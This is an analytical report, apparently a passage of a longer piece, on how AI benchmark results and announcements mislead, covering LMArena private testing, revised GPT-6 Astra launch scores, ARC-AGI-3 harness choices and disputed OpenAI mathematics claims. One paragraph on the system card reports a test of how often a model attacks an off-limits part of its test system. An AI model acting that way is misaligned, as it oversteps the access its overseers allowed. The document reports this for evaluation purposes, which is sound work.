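The Llama 4 launch also drew attention to how developers used LMArena to test unreleased models. They could enter these models under false names, collect votes and see the ratings privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several collections of LMArena data covering 2 million votes and 243 models. In a sample they gathered between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private models from Meta, all from the month before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google. Adding LMArena's separate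 ranking for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43.

Each rating comes from a limited number of votes, so the highest of many ratings is partly due to luck, as in the FrontierMath example of ten equally good versions. The Bradley-Terry method assumes that nobody has selected results in this way.

Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

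The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but the first version of their paper reports its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 model versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the result depends almost entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and the gain shrank further as new votes came in. LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

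A rough calculation supports LMArena on this. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 27 identical models would then be rated about 13 points too high on average, which corresponds to 52% of the votes instead of 50%. If the ratings were as uncertain as those of the two Aya copies, which had fewer votes, the excess would be about 20 points. In the Aya experiment, 17 points spanned only five places. Luck of this size could move a model up a few ranks, but it would not normally move one from 32nd to second.

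The bigger advantage comes from choosing among versions that really differ. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* treats this as a benefit, since part of a benchmark's purpose is to help find the best model. That would be a good argument if the developer then released the winner. But Meta published the rating of a version that visitors liked and released a different one, so its customers got no benefit from the selection.

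In its reply to the paper, LMArena also maintained that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but the Llama model in second place in April 2025 was not available to the public.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was a secret. LMArena had published a policy on it in March 2024, and Willison quoted the main rule on his blog that April, but the scale of the testing remained secret. In its reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing one did not. Willison already knew about the private tests, but wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the numbers surprised him. He wanted a footnote beside each top score showing how many versions the developer had tried and how they had scored.

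Private testing gives developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data collected on the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. They then trained a model on mixtures with different shares of LMArena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. The objection is reasonable, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and LMArena rankings.

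Both parties had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models. Cohere had complained to LMArena in November 2024 that visitors were seeing one of these models too rarely. LMArena was defending its own leaderboard. The count of 27 has held up best, because LMArena did not challenge it in its point-by-point reply.

### What LMArena changed

LMArena's policy of 27 May 2025 made some of the promised changes. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would mark the released model's rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Meta's 27 versions would have met that condition. LMArena also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July. On 18 September, LMArena extended the warning to every model that had been tested anonymously, under the label "preliminary", according to Arena's *Leaderboard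 Changelog* (2026).

Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't help when the developer releases a different model from the one tested, as happened with Maverick. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a rating shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test it again. The rule was not in the May 2025 policy, but Arena may have adopted it somewhat before April 2026.

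*The Leaderboard Illusion*'s two strictest proposals were to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. The site adopted neither. Under the rules in force in October 2026, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. The rules do not require anyone to publish how many versions a developer tested, so readers still can't tell whether a top rating comes from a developer's only attempt or from the best of thirty.

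## GPT-6 Astra: benchmark figures changed within hours of launch

OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 on a launch page with nine tables of benchmark scores. Within about three hours, it had changed at least eight of the scores without marking the changes. Testers in the Maverick case had to run the released model to notice the difference, but these changes could be found by comparing copies of the launch page that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, had stored throughout the afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared the copies for Fortune and published the comparison the next evening.

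### The changes in order

OpenAI first published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, then withdrew it. It told Fortune first that a software bug was the cause, then that it was an internet outage. Finally, it said that it could not disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the benchmark figures. At 3:32 p.m. OpenAI posted a link on X that led to an error message. Fortune could not open the page until nearly 5 p.m., so few people could have seen the first set of figures.

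The last column of this table comes from a 5 September copy of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous model, and the Claude models are Anthropic's.

| Benchmark and model | 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 3 September, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 September, evening | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
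| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

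Four of the eight changes made Astra look better against the other models and four made it look worse, although the technology news site TNW concluded in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the changes mostly favoured Astra. The two most striking changes favoured Astra. One halved its hallucination rate and the other lowered the score of its closest rival in mathematics by almost ten points, but OpenAI reversed both within two days. Of the three changes that lasted, two raised Anthropic's scores and one raised Astra's by 0.2 points.

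OpenAI had also changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, before publication. A draft it sent to journalists under embargo listed 98.6%, but the published page listed 99.9%.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the scaffold (another word for harness) and the evaluation run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs.

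Only variation between evaluation runs is noise in the statistical sense. If OpenAI runs the same model in the same harness repeatedly, the scores will differ by chance, but their average will stabilize over many runs. Averaging more runs does not remove the effect of a different checkpoint or harness, because the first changes the model and the second changes the test.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. He told Forlini that the checkpoint, harness, computing time and grading are all typically still changing in the last days before a launch, though he wanted companies to report what had changed. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. Asked about rerunning tests under different conditions to get a higher score, they said that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with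 marketing.

### How far chance can move a score on 41 problems

Since the June 2026 repair, Epoch AI has normally reported Tier 4 scores on the 41 private problems, so each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers, and Fable 5.1's three scores correspond to 36, 34 and 32.

If *p* is the share of problems a model solves and *n* is the number of problems, the standard error of the score is

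√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Fable 5.1's score of 87.8% on 41 problems has a standard error of √(0.878 × 0.122/41), or about 5.1 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, or 10 points either way. Reducing the standard error to one point would require about 1,070 problems.

This formula treats the 41 problems as a random sample of all possible problems. Two runs on the same 41 problems vary less than the formula implies, because a model solves some of them every time. Suppose Fable 5.1 always solves 28 problems, never solves one and has an even chance on each of the other 12. It will average 34, and two runs will differ by four or more problems about 15% of the time. So chance could account for a four-problem fall from 87.8% to 78%, and could easily account for Sol's one-problem fall from 83% to 80.5%.

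That doesn't mean chance caused either change, since somebody had to replace each published score. OpenAI may have swapped one run for another or taken Fable 5.1's score from a different source. Forlini notes that companies usually copy rivals' scores from published leaderboards. The launch page had no footnote on where its FrontierMath figures for Anthropic's models came from.

In the first version of the page, Astra missed one problem and Fable 5.1 missed five. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that lopsided would occur by chance 12% to 22% of the time, depending on whether Fable also missed the problem Astra missed. With the nine Fable misses implied by the 5:20 p.m. version, that probability drops to 1% or 2%, so for some hours an uncertain lead in mathematics looked clear.

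The lead soon mattered less. By 12 September, Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

### Changes that chance explains badly

The hallucination rates come from an internal OpenAI test, and OpenAI did not publish how many items it has. A fall from 4.2% to 2% would be within two standard errors if the test had fewer than about 500 items, but far outside that range if it had several thousand. Both models' rates fell at the same time, however, and both later returned to exactly their original values. New runs would be very unlikely to reproduce both figures, so OpenAI probably replaced the results of one set-up with those of another and then restored the originals.

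OpenAI confirmed that Sol had two different scores on the new ExploitBench, 5.5% and 11.5%, because of a change in settings. In this internal test, a model tries to turn 20 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Both scores, and Astra's 39%, would be consistent with ten attempts per flaw, which would mean Sol succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts in one case and 23 of 200 in the other. Chance alone would then produce a gap that large at most about 3% of the time.

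The company gave two accounts of the setting. It told Fortune that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that it does not sell for Sol, and that it might restore the lower figure. It had done so by 5 September, but in a new footnote it attributed the lower figure to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which it said customers would not face, and gave 11.5% as the score "when hitting fewer limits". Both accounts may be true, but they suggest different conclusions about which score is fairer. Astra's 39% is about seven times Sol's lower score and between three and four times the 11.5%.

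The HealthBench changes are small enough to be due to chance, but both Anthropic scores rose by similar amounts, so they may have a common cause. OpenAI tested these models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and used Opus 5's answer when Fable 5.1 refused a question. A change in the grading or in the handling of refusals could have raised the scores. Astra's 0.2-point increase on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is too small to be meaningful, since differences in computing resources alone moved scores by up to 6 points in Anthropic's tests on an earlier version of the benchmark.

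### ARC-AGI-3: 99.9% or 62.7%

Changing the harness had a much larger effect than any of these revisions. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays simple games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses and published the results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

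| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had described the two settings behind the gap 36 days earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. For Astra, the gap between the two harnesses was widest at low effort, at about 80 points, compared with 36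 at maximum effort.

There is a good case for each harness. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products and customers can turn them on, so the higher score is closer to what customers would get. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize told OpenAI in the summer that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. In September, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score from then on.

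Neither argument supports comparing scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch page listed Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which both came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol. Opus 5's 30.2% also doesn't measure what the model can do with help. According to TNW, Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

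The table probably also explains why the embargoed draft had a different figure. The draft's 98.6% matches the result at maximum effort, and the published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. The extra 1.3 points are probably luck, because more reasoning should not make the model worse and the other scores in that column show no steady trend above low effort. OpenAI therefore added about a point by choosing the best effort level and more than 35 points by its choice of harness.

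This caveat appeared at launch on 3 September, when ARC Prize published both scores. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower score that day. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison) listed the two side by side, with their costs of $19,000 and $26,000. But the next day TNW (2026) reported 99.9% against 7.8% without mentioning the harness, an omission it acknowledged on 6 September, three days after the launch.

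### The launch posts, the footnotes and the system card

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company believed Astra was the best model in the world for computer use, professional work, science, programming and cybersecurity, as reported by 李 (2026) in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. That passage of his post contains no scores or settings, so readers had to look elsewhere to learn how OpenAI had tested the model. In another post, quoted by Forlini, Altman mentioned "a little snag" in publishing the page but did not mention any changes to the figures.

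| Where | Test settings | Number of items | Best result across effort levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's posts, as quoted | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Opening of the launch page | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Notes at the end of the launch page | Harness and other exceptions for some tests | 20 for the new ExploitBench, none for FrontierMath or hallucinations | "Maximum at any effort" |
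| System card | Safeguards and effort level for many safety tests | 1,810 attacks in one security test, none for hallucinations | Several results at maximum effort only |

The launch page opened by calling Astra the world's most intelligent model and listing scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks. Its tables also included results where Astra trailed Fable 5.1. Astra scored 61.2 to Fable 5.1's 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

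According to the first footnote, Astra had used a different harness on ARC-AGI-3, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". The footnote omitted the 62.7% and the fact that the other models in the row had used the standard harness. Someone who read every footnote would therefore know that the harness was unusual but not that it had raised the score by more than half.

The rule about reasoning effort is also unclear for tests in which a lower score is better, because "maximum" could mean either the model's best result or its highest error rate. If OpenAI switched between the two readings, that might explain why the hallucination rates changed, though the company has not said so.

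OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sometimes gives different results from the launch page for what appears to be the same test. One such test measures how often a model facing a very hard hacking task attacks an off-limits part of the test system. The launch page reports a rate of 48.2% for Sol, while the system card reports 55.4% at maximum effort. The card describes the test in detail but does not explain the difference, which is probably due to the effort level.

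The card describes a hallucination test based on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Reuel and Hardy complained that the card gave "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of items. Without that number, outsiders could not tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% was noise.

### A change log for the card but not for the launch page

OpenAI added a dated change log to the system card, with entries for 9, 22 and 29 September. The 22 September entry, 19 days after the launch, corrects Astra's HealthBench scores because of a "misconfiguration" in the earlier tests. The new HealthBench Professional score is 64.7 points, compared with 63.4 on the launch page, so the error had apparently lowered Astra's score slightly. OpenAI did not list the old values or describe the misconfiguration.

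By 5 September, OpenAI had changed the text as well as the numbers on the launch page, but the page had no change log. Between the passages on the model's availability and its alignment, OpenAI had added a quotation from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. Kamradt does not mention in the quotation that ARC Prize measured that result in the adapted harness.

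On 10 September, OpenAI's Japanese edition of the page still had no change log. Its figures matched the English page of 5 September for all eight scores that had changed on launch day. But it gave an older Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, while the English page gave 87.8%, a difference of one problem. Without a change log, readers could not tell whether the Japanese page still showed an earlier number or OpenAI had changed the score again.

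## OpenAI's mathematics announcements: public posts compared with the results

OpenAI also announces that its models have solved particular mathematical problems. These claims contain no percentages, so they can have different faults from the scores on the Astra launch page. The proof may contain an error, someone may have already solved the problem, or the proof may use other people's ideas without crediting them. A computer can check for errors if someone writes the proof in a formal language, but finding the other two faults requires knowledge of the literature.

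Four such announcements drew wide attention between October 2025 and August 2026.

| Announcement | Date | Days to the first outside caveat | Days to OpenAI's first step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems | 17 October 2025 | 0 | 1 |
| First Proof | 14 February 2026 | 6 at most | 6 |
| Unit distances | 20 May 2026 | 0 | – |
| Ten results by Astra | 1 August 2026 | 0 | 5 at most |

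The first caveat about the Astra results was that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve. The first complaint about uncredited work came two days later.

### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which remain unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs erdosproblems.com, which marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff posted on X about using GPT-5 on problems listed there as open, and their description of the results changed within about a week. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) covers most of these events.

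| October 2025 | Writer | Wording | What it meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 October | Sébastien Bubeck, researcher | GPT-5 "solved" a problem by realising that someone had solved it 20 years ago | The model had found an old paper |
| Soon after | Mark Sellke, mathematician | Solutions to ten problems "listed as open" | Bloom's list was out of date |
| 17 October | Bubeck | GPT-5 had "found" solutions | Either of two things |
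| By 20 October | Kevin Weil, vice-president for science | Ten "previously unsolved" problems, "open for decades" | The model had produced new solutions |

Sellke's wording was accurate, since Bloom's site did list the problems as open. Weil left out the word "listed" and so claimed that the problems themselves were open. The verb "found" made this change easy to make, because it can mean either locating an existing proof or working out a new one. The Decoder pointed out that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase. He had explained the contribution correctly, as a joke, only days before.

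Bloom replied to Weil that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a solution. Weil had in effect used these labels as an answer key, and they were wrong for these ten problems. The Decoder quoted Bloom as writing "misinterpretation" instead of "misrepresentation", which shifts the blame from Weil to his readers.

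According to Marcus in *Erdosgate*, about 100,000 people saw Bubeck's post of Friday 17 October. Objections came within hours, and the next day Bubeck deleted the post and said that people had misunderstood him. Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that by early Monday Weil's post was gone too, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it had apologised. In a long explanation published later, Bubeck wrote that his posts had caused "a lot of unnecessary confusion", that he had meant to show how GPT-5 helps researchers find existing work, and that the moment called for "a more serious tone".

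At most three days passed between the claim and the apology. But people who read the post before it was deleted would have learned of the mistake only if they came across the dispute. The dispute also drew attention away from a useful result, because GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom, who maintains the list, had missed. Bloom called its ability to search the literature impressive enough without exaggeration.

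### Six likely proofs, then five

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set First Proof, a test of ten problems whose answers they had never published. The problems were lemmas, minor theorems that lead to a larger result. They released the problems on the 5th and their own solutions on the 14th. They barred humans from giving the AI models any mathematical help.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight California time on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he and his colleagues believed six "have a high chance of being correct". By the time Scientific American published *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. On 20 February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its attempt at problem 2, citing the organisers' commentary and analysis by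 other mathematicians. That left problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as likely correct, with several others still under review.

One failure in six doesn't show that Pachocki was overconfident. If each proof independently had a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of the six was wrong would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. At 80% each, it would be 74%. Pachocki stated his uncertainty when he made the claim, so the withdrawal did little to undermine it, whereas Weil's October claim was unqualified.

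eWeek's headline, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, left out the uncertainty. Nobody had called the problems impossible, and the mathematicians who wrote them had already solved all ten. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the organisers, had wanted problems that required some originality, and Scientific American compared them to problems a mathematician might give a talented graduate student.

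It is harder to tell how much of the work the model did alone than whether the proofs are correct. Pachocki admitted at the start that the attempt was a "chaotic sprint" whose method "leaves a lot to be desired". According to the post of 20 February, OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had earlier looked promising. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented, passed work back and forth between it and ChatGPT, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts themselves. They kept no clear record of the transcripts, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. OpenAI had since devised a way to prompt the model without human intervention but had tried it on only one of the proofs.

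Without transcripts, nobody can work out how much the help mattered. Lauren Williams of Harvard University, another organiser, asked how anyone could tell the human work from the AI's once people were involved.

After the release, the organisers also added a caveat about their own test, reporting that a proof almost identical to the one for problem 9 already existed and that an archived copy of a website contained a sketch for problem 1. Despite the sketch, the models the organisers tried failed to complete that proof. The models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. OpenAI counted problem 9 among its five without mentioning the existing proof.

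### A disproof published with its reservations

For its next major claim, OpenAI asked outsiders to check the proof before announcing the result. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, nine points spaced one unit apart in a line give eight such pairs, and arranging them in a three-by-three grid gives 12.

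Erdős showed in 1946 that a suitably scaled grid gives about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that the same was true of every arrangement. The model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. These arrangements have more pairs than the grid once *n* is large enough, however small *δ* is.

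The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model used more complicated number systems, which form lattices in many dimensions and have many more elements of length 1. Projecting part of such a lattice onto the plane gives the points. Each element of length 1 shifts points by one unit, so it creates many pairs of points one unit apart.

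OpenAI linked to a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians. Bloom had criticised the October claim. The nine confirmed the result, simplified the proof and each added their own assessment. They wrote in the first paragraph that the argument relied crucially on ideas from three earlier groups of researchers, and in a footnote that the model had produced the mathematics in one attempt and people had then improved the presentation with OpenAI's Codex.

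Human mathematicians added considerably to the original proof, which gave no value for *δ*, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. The simplified version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and a refinement by one of the nine, Will Sawin, gives 0.014. For *n* points, the construction guarantees *n* × *n*^*δ* pairs. The factor *n*^*δ* reaches 2 only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits if *δ* is the smaller value, but at about 3 × 10²¹ points if it is Sawin's.

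Bloom was impressed but had reservations. A proof that Erdős was right would have amazed him more than a counterexample, and he noted that the construction was, with hindsight, a natural generalisation of the original grid. He gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understood the subject better, but warned in the next paragraph that some might be disappointed because the proof contained no powerful new geometric tools. OpenAI's announcement page quoted the paragraph with the "moderated yes" and left out the one with the warning. The caveat appeared in the linked paper at the same time as the announcement, but most people probably read only the page.

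Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, published the next day, also reported that the outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, one of the nine, said they had recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the model had not credited. If a human had known those results and left them out, she said, it would be "professional malpractice". In May, the companion paper supplied the missing credit on the day of release.

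OpenAI had given the model the problem about two weeks before the announcement, which left time for mathematicians to find both the flaws in the write-up and the sources behind it. A misunderstanding by Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, was also corrected privately. He heard about the result from Bubeck in a video call and thought the model had proved the conjecture, but learned from an email the next morning that it had disproved it.

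### Ten results after a decade of "no progress"

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal, pre-release version of Astra. It originally wrote that the problems had all been open for at least ten years, with "no progress on the main result" in that time. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* no longer contains that phrase and now describes the problems as long-standing and of substantial interest to mathematicians. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported the change on 6 August, but OpenAI's page does not mention it.

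The dispute was not about correctness. For each result, OpenAI published a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Zvi reasonably noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announcement. Mathematicians have since gone beyond that check for one of the most striking results, on non-sofic groups. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, treats the result as established and lists later papers that extend it, including some by people who had questioned its novelty.

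In mathematics, a group is a set, such as the rotations of a cube, with a rule for combining its elements. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for more than 25 years nobody knew of a group without this property, until Astra constructed one.

Astra's proof depends on two earlier theorems, as the Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest explained on 4 August. The institute's Gábor Kun showed that the finite networks approximating certain groups break up into well-connected pieces. Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology then showed that an approximation on one such piece would force strong restrictions on other groups linked to it. Astra's new step was to match the pieces and extract one to which the second theorem applied. It then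 chose a linked group that breaks the restrictions, so the approximation cannot exist and the group is not sofic.

According to Scientific American, the two papers date from 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge argued that they showed people had not been stuck. Most readers would have taken OpenAI's "no progress" to mean that the field had stood still, although one of the two main ingredients was only seven years old. OpenAI could have defended its sentence on a narrow reading, because nobody before Astra had established "the main result", the existence of a non-sofic group.

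Another of the ten results concerns two players who cannot communicate but share a quantum connection, and who play many copies of a game at once. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that their chance of winning every copy falls at a polynomial rate as the number of copies grows. Astra proved that it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, published the day after the announcement, Yuen (2026) expressed great admiration, presumed that the proof was correct, and noted that it started where his own paper had left off. But he criticized the writing, which spent pages on routine preparation and then introduced the crucial step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. This makes it hard for readers to tell the new step from the routine ones.

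An OpenAI researcher sent Yuen and a few others the write-up a couple of days before the release, but Yuen was too busy to look at it. The mathematicians consulted in May had up to two weeks for a single proof. The August paper covers ten subjects in nearly 250 pages.

### The charge of misconduct

The sharpest objection came from Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and concerned sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill a space, in this case one with very many dimensions. Mathematicians prove upper limits on the density using special functions that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies introduced. Astra improved the best known limit. The second page of its proof applies the Mellin transform, a standard way of rewriting a function, to the Cohn–Elkies functions.

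In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, a statement dated 3 August, Miller (2026) objected that OpenAI presented this step as the first new idea of the work. The step had already appeared in a 2016 paper by Miller and a collaborator, which OpenAI did not cite. A web search for the names of the functions and the transform returned that paper as its first result.

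The sphere-packing and non-sofic cases differ once correctness, novelty and attribution are separate questions.

| | Sphere packing | Non-sofic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Lean certificate | Lean certificate, with later work extending the result |
| What was new | A better upper limit on density | The first example, and the step joining two known theorems |
| Earlier ideas used | The transform from the 2016 paper | Theorems by Kun and by Kun and Thom |
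| Credit in OpenAI's paper | None for the 2016 paper | Both theorems named as principal inputs |
| Credit in the announcement | None | None |

The full paper on non-sofic groups gave the credit that the short announcement left out. Fournier-Facio blamed the exaggeration on a "big PR machine" and said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas. For sphere packing, both the paper and the announcement left out the credit.

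By 6 August Miller had told Scientific American that OpenAI was disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and that the pattern "points to research misconduct". Three days earlier he had been less certain and had offered two possible explanations: OpenAI had been careless, or its model could not identify the sources of ideas it had absorbed in training. He wrote that he would like to believe the second.

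An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The company planned small updates to the paper that week, "consistent with standard academic practice". The spokesperson did not directly address Miller's 2016 paper, and on 16 August Miller added to his statement that he had still heard nothing from OpenAI.

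The evidence for a missing citation is strong, since anyone can compare the two papers, but there is only weak evidence that OpenAI left it out deliberately. Its careful credit to Kun and Thom counts against a policy of hiding sources. Miller gave differing impressions of how much the borrowed step mattered. In his statement, he compared the case to an academic who plagiarises "less-critical details" of a stunning result, whereas Scientific American reported that the proof hinges on the argument. His paper contradicts the description of the step as new, but not the sentence about a decade without progress, because it came out in March 2016, more than ten years before the announcement.

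OpenAI had itself raised the subject of attribution in the announcement. It expressed respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, and argued that claiming human authorship of an AI-generated proof would be misleading. That argument covers credit for writing the proof but not credit for the ideas in it, which was what Miller and Fournier-Facio were asking about.

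### What the ten results show about the model

Willison (2026) also pointed out, on the day of the announcement, that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems Astra had failed to solve. OpenAI described the ten as "a selection". Its researcher Noam Brown soon confirmed, in a post that Zvi quotes, that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he did not say how many.

The total cost of the search is also unknown without the number of problems attempted. OpenAI estimated that the tokens (units of text) needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, though Willison took that to be the cost of each solution. Either way, the figure covers only the successes. If Astra had attempted 100 problems at an average of $200 each and solved ten, the search would have cost $20,000, and a mathematician who wanted one particular problem solved would have had a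 10% chance.

OpenAI also didn't report whether older models could have done the same. Within about a day, Levent Alpöge, who had earlier disproved another famous conjecture using Anthropic's Claude Fable, had used that model to solve five of the ten problems with a generic prompt and no internet access. This weakens the inference that only Astra could have produced the results. It doesn't show that the two models are equally capable, because Alpöge already knew which ten problems an AI model could solve, and picking them out of a long list is part of the work.

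### Why the objections came so quickly

Each of these announcements named particular problems, and a few people, including some who wrote it, know the literature on each problem thoroughly. Bloom could judge Weil's claim at once because it depended on his own list. Miller recognised his own method after reading less than two pages of the sphere-packing proof. These experts didn't need OpenAI's cooperation or access to the model, since the claim, the proof and the earlier papers were all public.

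The mathematicians also had a personal reason to speak up, since they lose recognition when their theorems go uncredited. Nobody's reputation depended on whether a hidden test in SWE-Bench Pro was too strict. Fame probably helped too.

How quickly caveats appeared depended on the kind of fault. People who know the earlier work can recognise within hours or days that a result repeats it, but an error in a research-level proof can take longer to find. OpenAI took six days to withdraw its claim about First Proof's problem 2, even though the organisers had published their own solutions for comparison. In August, Lean had already checked for errors of logic, so the experts could focus on novelty and credit.

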